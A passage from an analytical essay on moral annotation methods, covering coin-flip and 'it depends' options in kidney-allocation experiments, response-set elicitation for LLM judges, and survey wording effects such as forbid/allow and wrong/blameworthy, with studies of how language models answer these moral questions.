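In the small-difference model, a patient's score is their utility minus the other patient's, and the coin flip's score is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, a person flips the coin 58% of the time when the patients' utilities are equal, 47% when they are one unit apart, and 12% when they are three units apart. In the large-difference model, the coin flip's score rises twice as fast as the gap between the patients, so people flip when one patient's utility is much higher than the other's. McElfresh and colleagues call this model counter-intuitive and include it for completeness.

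Two more models score each patient by that patient's own utility. If neither patient seems good enough, a person may not want to choose either, so the both-undesirable model again gives the coin flip a fixed score, which is the highest of the three when both utilities are low. If both patients seem to deserve the kidney, turning one away may be painful, so the both-desirable model scores the coin flip at twice the utility of the less preferred patient, minus a threshold.

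The conflict model covers cases in which each patient has some advantage over the other. A patient's score is their margin on the feature where they compare worst with the other patient, and the coin flip's score is a fixed threshold. If one patient is younger and the other drinks less, both score badly, so the coin flip tends to have the highest score. A patient outscores it only by being far enough ahead on every feature.

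The researchers also assume that a person who would have flipped a coin, but can't, either chooses at random or keeps drawing from her own leanings until she lands on a patient. Choosing at random has the same effect as splitting her vote, while following her leanings has the same effect as dropping it. If everyone had the same leanings, a little over half of the would-be coin flippers would have to follow those leanings to produce the 71% estimated above.

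### Which models fitted

In a second, larger experiment, McElfresh and colleagues gave each participant forty randomly generated pairs of patients. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, for example by giving the kidney to a patient who had already died, they had 132 people who could flip a coin and 132 who couldn't. They recruited the forced-choice group second, so the comparison was not randomized. They also set aside 26 people who could flip a coin but never did, about a fifth of that group. They fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested them on the other half.

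For each model, the table shows how many people's answers it predicted better than the other models did. It also shows the probability that the model typically gave to the answer a person chose, converted from the median test score. For comparison, the researchers included a standard logit model of choice, a small neural network and random guessing.

| Model | Best for, coin flip offered (106 people) | Typical probability | Best for, forced choice (132 people) | Typical probability |
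|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 0.43 | 26 | 0.63 |
| Large difference | 11 | 0.41 | 31 | 0.63 |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Both desirable | 22 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Conflict | 0 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 30 | 0.32 | 61 | 0.61 |
| Random guessing | 1 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.50 |

Among people who could flip a coin, the small-difference model was the best fit more often than any other model that includes a reason for flipping. The both-desirable model came second. The neural network was the best fit slightly more often than either, but for the typical person it did worse than random guessing, probably because it had only twenty answers to learn from. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people flip coins for different reasons. This is plausible, but a typical probability of 0.44 is not much better than 0.41, and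 with twenty test answers per person, chance must have decided some of the rankings. When the researchers used 100 people's answers to predict those of the whole population, the small-difference model alone did about as well as a mixture of two models.

The forced-choice results are even weaker evidence about indecision. The small-difference and large-difference models are opposite accounts of when people flip, yet they predicted forced choices equally well. They score the patients in the same way and differ only in how they score the coin flip, which this group was never offered. Their lead over the logit model may also have a technical cause. They score each patient by the gap between the two utilities, which puts the patients' scores twice as far apart as in the models that use each patient's own utility. McElfresh and colleagues limited the weight of each feature to between −1 and 1,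 which restricted how confident the models with the smaller gap could be.

The weights were similar in both groups. People favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents, whether or not they could flip a coin. This fits the first experiment, where the option to flip a coin changed how many people committed to a patient but not which patient they chose more often.

### Language models offered the coin flip

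Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave fourteen of these pairs to language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and compared their answers with people's. The models read the same description of the kidney shortage that people had read, and each answered the series sixty times. In the forced-choice version, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while no model departed from its own usual choice more than 6.2% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, since questioning one model sixty times is more like questioning one person sixty times than questioning sixty people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that people who use a deployed model do repeatedly question a single system.

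The coin flip allows a better comparison because one person can choose it as easily as a crowd can. The models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models did, but still much less often than people did.

Dickerson and colleagues then replaced "Flip a coin" with four other answers, "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The first three match reasons for indecision that McElfresh and colleagues had modelled. The wording changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose this option over either patient, but indecision stayed rare under every version. These answers are not quite substitutes for a coin flip, because a coin flip gives the kidney to someone and an answer like "Both patients deserve the kidney" leaves the decision unmade. The prompt told the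 models to choose a recipient, so a model that avoided the reworded answers may simply have been following that instruction.

Some of the models' decisiveness also depended on the set-up. They normally had their earlier answers in the conversation. When Dickerson and colleagues removed these, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped a coin every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one such pair. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had a larger effect. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped a coin. But they produced a lot of gibberish at that setting, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear answer, so these coin flips are poor evidence of hesitation.

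Training on human answers made models choose a coin flip more often, but often on the wrong pairs. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from McElfresh and colleagues' second experiment. None of the four had chosen a coin flip before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the person's own coin flips. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, so a model could not tell whether it was predicting someone who flipped often or one of the 26 people who never did.

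Not all language models avoid indecision. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. On concrete dilemmas, some models almost always stayed neutral, while Llama models mostly picked a side.

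In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found the reverse of the earlier kidney result. In their scenarios, one patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet may have contributed to the kidney disease. Respondents could give the kidney to either patient or have it "decided randomly". Most people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit, but the models usually chose the random draw. The two studies used different patients, questions and sets of models, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result.

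On a five-point scale, the models in the later study rated the second patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 on average, almost exactly the human average of 4.42. They also answered that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, so their random choice looks more like a position on what should count than like indecision. McElfresh and colleagues allow that some of their human participants may also have flipped a coin because they thought it was fair. The votes alone can't identify these participants, though interviews could help. A researcher who dropped their coin flips or split them between the patients would misreport their judgment.

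## "It depends" and answers that allow more than one verdict

"It depends" gives no verdict, and the annotators who choose it may mean quite different things. In the earlier example of a white lie told to get out of a party, one annotator might want to know whether the liar was bored or having a panic attack, and would give a firm verdict once she knew. Another might have all the facts he wants but find the reasons for and against the lie about equally strong. A third might think sensible people could call the lie wrong or acceptable, whatever her own view. A fourth might not want to judge a stranger, or might just want to get on to the next item.

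Researchers who offer a single "it depends" button count all four people together, although each answer calls for different treatment.

| What the annotator means | What might change her answer | What the researcher should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Learning the fact | Rewrite the item and ask again |
| The reasons balance | A change in the stakes | Count it as a verdict of its own |
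| Both verdicts are reasonable | Perhaps nothing | Count it towards both verdicts |
| She would rather not judge | A better reason to answer | Treat it as a missing answer |

Some protocols drop "it depends" answers. This is right only for annotators who didn't want to judge, and even then it can bias the label if they would have judged differently from the rest.

Suppose the five undecided annotators all needed to know whose party it was. If the researchers add that it was a sister's wedding, the five might all join the two who called the lie wrong, and if they add that it was a colleague's drinks, the five might all join the three who called it acceptable. In that case, the item looked contested only because it combined two fairly clear cases. But if the five found the reasons evenly balanced, extra facts like these wouldn't help, and the item really is contested. The "It depends" count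 is five in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Annotators may also answer "it depends" because the question is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context, from vague tasks, which use a poorly defined concept. An annotator may know every detail of a story and still be unsure whether "wrong" covers bad manners.

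### What annotators ask when they need another fact

For *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected the questions people ask when a description gives too little information. They wanted to train a language model to ask such questions before Delphi, an earlier model, gave a moral verdict on a short description. They showed each of 6,425 situations to five crowdworkers and told them to imagine that a colleague had asked for their advice or judgment on it. Each worker then wrote one question whose answer would help them judge better.

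The answer to a good clarifying question can strengthen or weaken the usual verdict. Offering someone a cup of coffee is generally nice. It is courteous if the person is a colleague but irresponsible if the person is a toddler, so it is worth asking "Who did you offer it to?" but usually not "When did you offer it?"

Two or more of the five workers wrote exactly the same question for only 10% of the situations, and all five began with the same question word for only 8%. Exact matching can miss agreement, though, because workers can word the same question differently. For "tipping people decently", all five questions were worded differently, but three were about how good the service was. For a situation in which Jeff ignores a comment and laughs about it with his boss, four of the five workers asked what the comment was. So some situations lack one obvious fact, while others could be filled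 out in several ways.

Every worker had to write a question, even if they thought the verdict was obvious, because they could not answer that the description was sufficient. A forced choice similarly requires everyone to pick a verdict. The questions therefore don't show that the workers were undecided about all 6,425 situations.

Being able to ask a question also doesn't mean that the verdict depends on the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues tested their trained model on 500 situations. They asked people to judge each situation, then to think of one answer to the model's question that would support their judgment and another that would flip it. People could think of a supporting answer 73% of the time, but a flipping answer only 47% of the time. For a simple "why" question about the same situations, the figures were 60% and 41%. These questions came from models, and people's own questions might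 more often have answers that would flip the judgment. If they don't, many of the facts annotators say they need would only make them surer of their first judgment.

An "it depends" option would be more useful if researchers asked the annotators who chose it what their answer depends on. If most of them want to know whether the service was good, for example, a researcher can write one version of the item with good service and one with bad, and collect labels for both. If they all ask about different things, no single rewrite will settle the item. Annotators who can't name anything may have thought the reasons on each side were balanced, or may not have wanted to answer.

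### Ticking every reasonable verdict

Another approach is to let annotators tick every verdict that could reasonably apply. This is the *response-set elicitation* of Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the retitled version of the paper whose proof the white lie illustrated. If the question is "Is it wrong?", an annotator can report one of three response sets: "wrong" alone, "not wrong" alone, or both. Guerdan and colleagues connect these sets with the verdicts that the same people would give in a forced choice:

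$$\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}(\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^*).$$

In the equation $\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{E}\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$, the vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$ lists the share of annotators who hold each response set when they do the task carefully. The matrix $\mathbf{E}$ describes rater error, such as overlooking a verdict or ticking one by mistake. For each set that an annotator really holds, it gives the probability that she reports each of the three sets. The product $\mathbf{E}\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$ is the distribution of response sets that a researcher would collect. For each reported set, the selection matrix $\mathbf{F}$ gives the probability that the annotator picks each verdict when she may pick only one. The result, $\mathbf{O}$, is the forced-choice distribution, the shares of annotators who answer "wrong" and "not wrong".

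For our question, the selection matrix is

$$\mathbf{F} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows stand for picking "wrong" and "not wrong", and the columns stand for the sets "wrong" alone, "not wrong" alone, and both. People who find only one verdict reasonable pick it, which explains the ones and zeros. People who find both reasonable pick "wrong" with probability $f$. If nobody makes mistakes, $\mathbf{E}$ changes nothing, and the top row gives the formula $w + fb$ we used for the white lie.

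Guerdan and colleagues assume that selection depends on the item and the response set but not on the annotator. This is doubtful for moral judgments, because among people who find both verdicts reasonable, strict ones may tend to pick "wrong" and easy-going ones "not wrong". The equation still holds for the whole crowd if $f$ is the crowd's average, but a researcher who measures $f$ in one crowd can't assume it is the same in another.

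### Two crowds with the same label

In crowd A, everyone finds both verdicts reasonable, and 80% pick "wrong" when they have to choose. In crowd B, 80% find only "wrong" reasonable and 20% find only "not wrong" reasonable. If nobody makes mistakes, a forced choice gives the same share of "wrong" answers in both crowds. The share is $0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for crowd A and $0.8 + f \times 0 = 0.8$ for crowd B, where $f$ is the fraction who pick "wrong" among people who find both verdicts reasonable.

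| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick "wrong" in a forced choice | 80% | 80% |
| Accept "wrong" as reasonable | 100% | 80% |
| Accept "not wrong" as reasonable | 100% | 20% |
| Agreement rate, forced choice | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Agreement rate, response sets | 1 | 0.68 |

Both items are labeled "wrong" and pass a filter that requires 80% agreement. A model trained on these labels cannot learn that one crowd was split between two firm views, while nobody in the other ruled out any answer.

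Everyone in crowd A agreed that either verdict was reasonable, but the forced choice made them look divided. It lowered measured agreement, much as the two-answer question about men and women did in the Moral Machine follow-up, so it did not manufacture consensus, at least by the definition used so far. It did give the item a verdict that may not deserve much weight.

Asking the same people twice might distinguish the crowds. If the members of crowd A choose afresh each time, 32% of them will give a different verdict the second time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), whereas nobody in crowd B will. But crowd A may be as consistent as crowd B if its members remember their first answer or habitually say "wrong" when in doubt. In that case, only a different question would distinguish the crowds.

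The same error can also shift response sets more than forced choices. Suppose one in ten people in crowd A overlook "not wrong" and tick only "wrong". The share who accept "not wrong" falls from 100% to 90%. Under the model, the share of "wrong" answers in a forced choice rises only two points, from 0.80 to $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. A forced choice can therefore look more stable than response sets because it records less of what people think.

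With response sets, a researcher can publish the share of annotators who accept each verdict, or list every verdict whose share exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, crowd A's item gets both labels and crowd B's gets only "wrong". Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who use the ratings should decide what to do with items that got both. A moderator might want to remove a comment that is toxic on one reasonable reading, whichever label raters would have picked if forced to choose one.

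They also argue that agreement between people and models should be measured on response sets instead of forced choices. I don't think this carries over to moral labels. An annotator who marks more than one verdict as one that "could reasonably apply" may be undecided, or she may have decided but respect people who disagree. Crowd A might be mostly convinced that the lie was wrong, yet accept that a decent person could think otherwise. In that case the 80% reflects their convictions, and a researcher who collected only response sets would lose that information.

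Response sets also don't distinguish some kinds of "it depends". An annotator who is missing a fact will probably tick both verdicts, because each is right in some version of the story, and so will someone who thinks reasonable people differ. The model doesn't include an empty set, so an annotator who finds the reasons too evenly balanced to warrant either verdict has no set to report. It also has no set for people who would rather not judge.

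### Tests on toxicity and other ratings

Guerdan and colleagues tested how the response format affects the choice of a *judge*, a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of people. Evaluators usually choose the judge whose forced choices best match those of human raters. This can penalize a model that accepts the same verdicts as people but picks a different one when forced to choose. It can also favor a model that matches people's forced choices perfectly but differs from them in which verdicts it accepts, as crowd B differs from crowd A.

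In the final version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared 9 commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets. (An earlier version gave 8 models and 30%.) The tasks involved rating text for properties such as toxicity, factuality and relevance, not judging moral dilemmas.

The human response sets behind such comparisons are also partly guesswork. Existing datasets usually contain only forced choices, so the researchers had to model which answers raters would have ticked if allowed more than one. The toxicity study in an early version of the paper shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. It used a collection of online comments in which raters had answered "very toxic", "toxic", or an option that merged "not toxic" with "hard to say". Raters in the merged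 group had not been asked whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried assuming that different shares of them would, from 0 to 40%. They then counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters would have accepted "toxic", and checked how often each model made the same decision.

| Assumed share of the merged group who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 matches people | Mistral Small matches people |
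|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude is far better at one end of the table and far worse at the other. A comment that only 20% of raters called toxic counts as non-toxic under the first assumption. Under the last, it counts as toxic because 52% of its raters would accept "toxic" ($0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8$). Mistral Small's jump from 6% to 100% would occur if it flagged every comment and the assumption gradually turned every comment toxic. If that is what happened, its win at 40% doesn't reflect subtle judgment of toxicity. The study is good evidence that the unmeasured response sets can decide which model ranks first, but much weaker evidence about which model should.

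The obvious remedy is to let raters answer "maybe" when they find both verdicts reasonable. In simulations from the same early version, this made each rating more informative. One rating per item with "maybe" was enough to choose judges as good as those chosen from three ratings per item without it. But the simulated raters in this comparison made no errors. They chose "maybe" whenever they found both verdicts reasonable, and never for other reasons, such as being tired.

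### An easy way out

Survey researchers have long worried that real respondents are less scrupulous. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes experiments that randomly assigned respondents to versions of the same question with or without a middle answer. Many more people chose the middle answer when it was offered, but the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same.

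Many of the people who chose the middle answer would therefore have taken a side if pressed, and would have split roughly as everyone else did. When this pattern holds, a researcher who needs a two-way label can drop the middle answers without much harm. The pattern held only loosely for the kidney patients, where people who flipped a coin seem to have leaned less strongly towards the majority's choice than the others did. It fails completely in our white lie example, but only because we made all five undecided annotators lean the same way.

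These experiments don't show why people choose the middle. Some may have a slight leaning that they consider too weak to report, and for them the middle answer is accurate. Others may choose it to avoid effort. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined this explanation for "no opinion" answers in nine experiments in three household surveys. People were most likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, answered in private, or put little effort into answering, and on questions that came late in the survey. Leaving the option out did not make people's reported attitudes less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues took these results as a sign that the option lets some people avoid the work of reporting opinions they do have.

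Offering "it depends" to crowdworkers is risky because they work in private, they often go through long lists of items, and many lose money by thinking longer. Some apparent moral uncertainty in a dataset might come from bored workers choosing that option.

"No opinion" and "it depends" are different answers. An annotator with no opinion about a white lie has no judgment to report, whereas one who answers "it depends" may have thought hard about it. Removing the "it depends" option doesn't make a bored annotator think, because she can click "wrong" just as quickly, and her answer then looks the same as a considered one. If the survey findings carry over to moral annotation, offering the option will lead researchers to overestimate indecision, while omitting it will hide both indecision and boredom.

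The researcher can check whether bored annotators are answering "it depends" to save effort by shuffling the items for each annotator. If the share of these answers still rises towards the end of the session, or if a few annotators give most of them and give them unusually fast, she has reason to suspect that they are.

It would be better if every answer took the same effort. If only those who choose "it depends" have to write what it depends on, tired annotators will learn to give a verdict instead, which replaces one bias with its opposite. An instruction to tick all reasonable verdicts has the same fault, because a hurried annotator can stop after one tick. The form can avoid this by asking everyone separately whether "wrong" would be a reasonable verdict and whether "not wrong" would be. Annotators can then also answer no to both, which the three response sets don't allow. A third question,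 about the annotator's own verdict, would distinguish the convinced but tolerant crowd A from the firmly divided crowd B. Each item would then need three answers instead of one, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that even response sets can mean more work for raters and higher costs.

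## "Wrong", "forbidden", "acceptable", "permitted": experiments on the moral word

A researcher can also keep the list of answers fixed and change one word of the question. Donald Rugg (1941) asked half of a sample whether the government should forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should allow them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) recounts that 54% of the first half would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second half would not allow them. The answers differ by 21 points, even though forbidding a speech and not allowing it sound like the same policy.

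### Neither forbidden nor allowed

Schuman and Presser found the same gap in three experiments in the mid-1970s. According to the Brookings essay *Is Popular Rule Possible?*, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Holleman (1999) pooled the research on this pair of verbs since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*. She found that people are generally more likely to answer "no" to "forbid" than "yes" to "allow". The average effect was large, but Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) point out in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that it varied enough between experiments for some to show the opposite. Rugg's 21-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of another pair of words.

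Hippler and Schwarz (1986) attribute the gap to indifferent people, who they argue endorse neither verb and so answer "no" to both questions. Their paper, *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults. If indifference were the whole explanation, Rugg's sample would consist of 54% who wanted the speeches banned, 25% who wanted them allowed, and 21% who were indifferent, with the 21% accounting for the gap between the two questions.

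Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, used ten experiments to test whether people with moderate opinions avoid "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" because both sound extreme. This explained only part of the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions. She also found that answers to "allow" questions have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, so people who give the same answer to "allow" may have less in common.

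A similar gap could appear between "wrong" and "acceptable". Suppose the researchers ask the ten annotators of the white lie only "Is it wrong?", and the five who think it depends answer "no" because "wrong" seems too strong. The count is 8 to 2 for "not wrong". If the researchers ask only "Is it acceptable?", the same five may answer "no" again because they don't want to approve of the lie, making the count 7 to 3 for "not acceptable". A dataset whose only labels are "wrong" and "acceptable" has to store the first result as "acceptable" and the second as "wrong".

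Both questions hide the five annotators' indecision, as the earlier forced choice did. The corrected agreement rate, $S$, is 0.29 for "Is it wrong?" and 0.07 for "Is it acceptable?", compared with −0.03 when "it depends" was an option.

Even when no annotators are undecided, "not wrong" covers more than "acceptable". It includes heroic conduct and conduct too trivial to judge, and it covers still more if annotators are asked only whether something is clearly wrong, as in ETHICS. "Acceptable" often suggests there is something to tolerate. Few people would call it wrong to run into a burning house to save a child, but "acceptable" would be an odd way to describe it.

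The two questions may also produce the opposite error. Kamoen and colleagues report that earlier research on other word pairs often found that people tend to agree with both versions of a question. In their own twelve experiments, readers rated texts with thirteen pairs of adjectives, such as "personal" and "impersonal". For five of the pairs, people were more likely to disagree with the negative word than to agree with the positive one, as with "forbid" and "allow". The average gap for "personal" and "impersonal" was 0.59 points on a roughly seven-point scale, but it varied a good deal between experiments.

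These were ratings of texts, and Rugg's question was about policy, so neither shows how large the gap between "wrong" and "acceptable" is for everyday conduct. Researchers can measure that gap by giving each question to a random half of their annotators.

Question wording may have less influence on people who know a subject well. Holleman and colleagues reversed the wording of sixteen statements in a field experiment with 31,112 users of a Dutch website that matches voters with parties. The wording affected answers both for pairs like "allow" and "ban" and for statements with an added "not", mainly among users with less education and less interest in politics. If the same is true of moral judgments, wording should matter most for conduct that annotators have never thought about.

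### Four adjectives, one per person

Moral psychologists had been comparing experiments that asked whether conduct was wrong, forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, without knowing whether the choice of word mattered. To test this, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave fifteen short stories to 740 people on Mechanical Turk. Three were trolley problems. Others involved victimless taboos, such as incest and cannibalism. In others, a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, narrowly misses one, or runs a light when nobody is there. Two described someone eating strange food sloppily, once in private and once in public.

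After each story, participants rated a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), with 5 as the neutral midpoint. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the four adjectives and put "morally" in front of it for half of the sample. Each participant kept the same phrase for all fifteen stories, so the experiment compares the words across different people, and no participant could compare one word with another.

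| Average rating | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen stories | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Taboos without victims | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Sloppy eating | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

People were readier to call conduct wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the largest gap across all the stories was only 0.36 points. The adjective accounted for about 1.9% of the variation between people's ratings (a generalized eta-squared of .019), and the word "morally" for 0.8%. For the three trolley problems, the order of the stories affected ratings far more than either did. The average rating was 3.73 when people began with the bystander who diverts the train and 4.90 when they ended with him.

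O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different moral words. They stress that wording did not move ratings of the taboos or the sloppy eating across the midpoint, so it changed how strongly people condemned the conduct but not which side they took. This is true of the averages for each group of stories, but not of every story. When the person ate sloppily in public, the average was 5.52 without "morally" and 4.44 with it, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint. Participants apparently thought that the diner had done something wrong but not morally wrong, a sensible distinction between manners and morals.

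### How a third of a point can change a label

A small change in the average can decide the majority label of a contested item. Suppose the ratings of an item form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is typical of these stories. The share of people who rate it above the midpoint is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-5}{2.4}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations from its centre. In the first two rows of the table, two invented items lose 0.36 points when the question changes from "wrong" to "blameworthy". The third row uses the averages for eating sloppily in public, without and with "morally".

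| Item | First wording: average, share above 5 | Second wording: average, share above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, near the midpoint | 5.18, 53% | 4.82, 47% |
| Invented, clearly wrong | 7.50, 85% | 7.14, 81% |
| Sloppy eating in public | 5.52, 59% | 4.44, 41% |

The shares are approximate because people could give only whole numbers and some chose exactly 5. Even so, the same shift changes the majority label of the first item but not of the second. An effect that explains 2% of the variation can be unimportant to a psychologist comparing averages but matter to someone who stores one label per item.

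An 80% agreement filter would drop both items whose labels flip, under either wording, so the labels that remain would not flip. But wording can change which items pass. An item with an average of 7.20 for "wrong" would have 82% of ratings above the midpoint and stay in the dataset. If the average fell by 0.36 for "blameworthy", the share would be 78%, and the item would be dropped.

### Six terms for the same act

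Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, conclude that moral words are not interchangeable. They recruited 660 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each one of five dilemmas in which someone could commit a fairly small moral offence to prevent a greater harm. Participants read three versions of their dilemma. One didn't mention the law, one said the act was legal, and one said it was a crime punishable by four years in jail.

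For each version, participants judged how wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable the act was, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action. The abstract counts seven terms, but the method section lists these six. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, with higher ratings meaning harsher judgments. The average rating was 4.37 when the act was a crime, 3.90 when the law wasn't mentioned, and 3.35 when the act was legal.

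The law affected judgments of impermissibility most, with an eta-squared of .031, compared with .015 to .018 for the other terms. Each of these figures measures how much ratings for one word depend on the law, so they can't be compared directly with the .019 that O'Hara and colleagues report for how much ratings depend on the word.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal don't give an effect size for the words themselves, but they report how much adding the word or the law to their statistical models improved the fit to the ratings. In the analysis that grouped ratings by participant, adding the word improved the fit by 25 on a chi-squared scale, and adding the law improved it by 955. In the analysis by dilemma, the improvements were 4 for the word, which was not statistically significant, and 306 for the law. They also compared the models using two scores that penalize complexity. On the stricter one,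 the Bayesian information criterion, the best model in both analyses includes the law but not the word.

The two studies largely agree that the choice of word has a small effect, but they differ on whether a small effect is important. Effect size is a reasonable test of whether results can be compared across studies, and here the effect was small. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal ask instead whether the words mean the same thing, and even a small difference can show that they don't. Their result for "impermissible" is useful to dataset builders because an annotator asked whether an act is permissible may consult the law of her own country, even though the item doesn't mention it. However, that result needs replication, since it did not hold up in the analysis by dilemma.

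The designs also encouraged different answers. In the 2010 experiment, each participant saw all the stories but only one adjective, although Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal mistakenly say that each participant saw a random term for each dilemma. In their own 2017 experiment, everyone applied all six terms to the same act, which they consider an advantage because people could compare the terms directly. But a person who rates whether an act is wrong and then whether it is impermissible will probably assume that the second question is about something new. The 2017 design shows what distinctions people can draw when prompted to. Annotators usually answer one question about a long list of items, so the 2010 design is closer to their work.

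Participants gave the harshest ratings for "should" and "best action". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these terms draw attention to the calculation of costs and benefits, and that participants condemned the act to avoid seeming callous. A simpler explanation may be that some participants thought the sacrifice was permissible but not required. They would deny that the act is wrong, which counts as a lenient rating, and also deny that the person should do it, which counts as a harsh one. Similarly, some people would neither forbid a speech nor endorse allowing it.

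Some people use "should" and "permissible" inconsistently. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite an experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) in which more people said a trolley should be diverted than said diverting it was permissible. If their answers are taken literally, some people must have thought a bystander should do something he isn't permitted to do.

### Choosing which judgment to collect

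If different moral words call for different judgments, differences in the answers aren't necessarily distortions. The review *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) distinguishes evaluations of something as good or bad, judgments about norms, judgments of wrongness and judgments of blame. Judgments about norms concern what people should do or are forbidden to do, while judgments of blame concern a particular person and depend on factors such as why she acted and whether she could have prevented the outcome. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle does something nurses must not do, but few people would blame her.

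Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied what people in his stories wanted, what they believed and what harm they caused. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on the person's state of mind, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the person had caused harm. So people would judge it very wrong to put sugar in a rival's coffee believing that it is poison, but they might blame the person less than a successful poisoner. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal reverse these results in their summary, saying that wrongness depends on the harm and blame on the state of mind. O'Hara and colleagues correctly report one of the findings, that people judged a harmless act more wrong than blameworthy only when the person had intended harm and believed the act would cause it.

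The stories about the drunk driver offer a rough check of Cushman's account, which predicts that a pedestrian's death should affect ratings of "blameworthy" more than ratings of "wrong". When participants read about the death first, they rated the driver who killed someone 0.40 points higher on "wrong" than the one who ran the light on an empty street, and 0.35 points higher on "blameworthy". (Several averages for the opposite order seem to be in the wrong rows of the published table.) The predicted difference doesn't appear. But participants judged all three drivers and may have wanted to be consistent, and their ratings were already so high that a death could hardly raise them.

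A dataset builder needs to decide which judgment the label should record before choosing the word. If she wants to know whether people object to what someone did, "blameworthy" is a poor substitute for "wrong", since annotators may excuse the person without approving of the act. Annotators may also read "forbidden" as a question about which rules exist and answer it without giving their own opinion.

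The item itself often contains a moral word. *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) reports an experiment in which people decided whether they or a stranger would receive 50 cents. The payments were the same for everyone, but the choice was described with one of six words, from negative ones such as "steal" to positive ones such as "donate". The words changed how often people let the stranger have the money, and other participants' ratings of how right or wrong each word sounded helped to explain the changes. The experiment measured what people did with their own money, not how they judged someone else, but it suggests that an item about "stealing" from a shared jar already implies part of the judgment annotators are asked to make, whereas "taking" leaves them to decide whether it was theft.

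### Asking a language model the opposite question

Researchers also ask language models moral questions, and the models can be far more sensitive to wording than people are. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reversed yes/no questions about moral dilemmas, so that "yes" to one version recommended the same action as "no" to the other. Most of the models they tested were biased towards "no", so their advice changed with the wording. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether someone should break a promise and when asked whether he should keep it.

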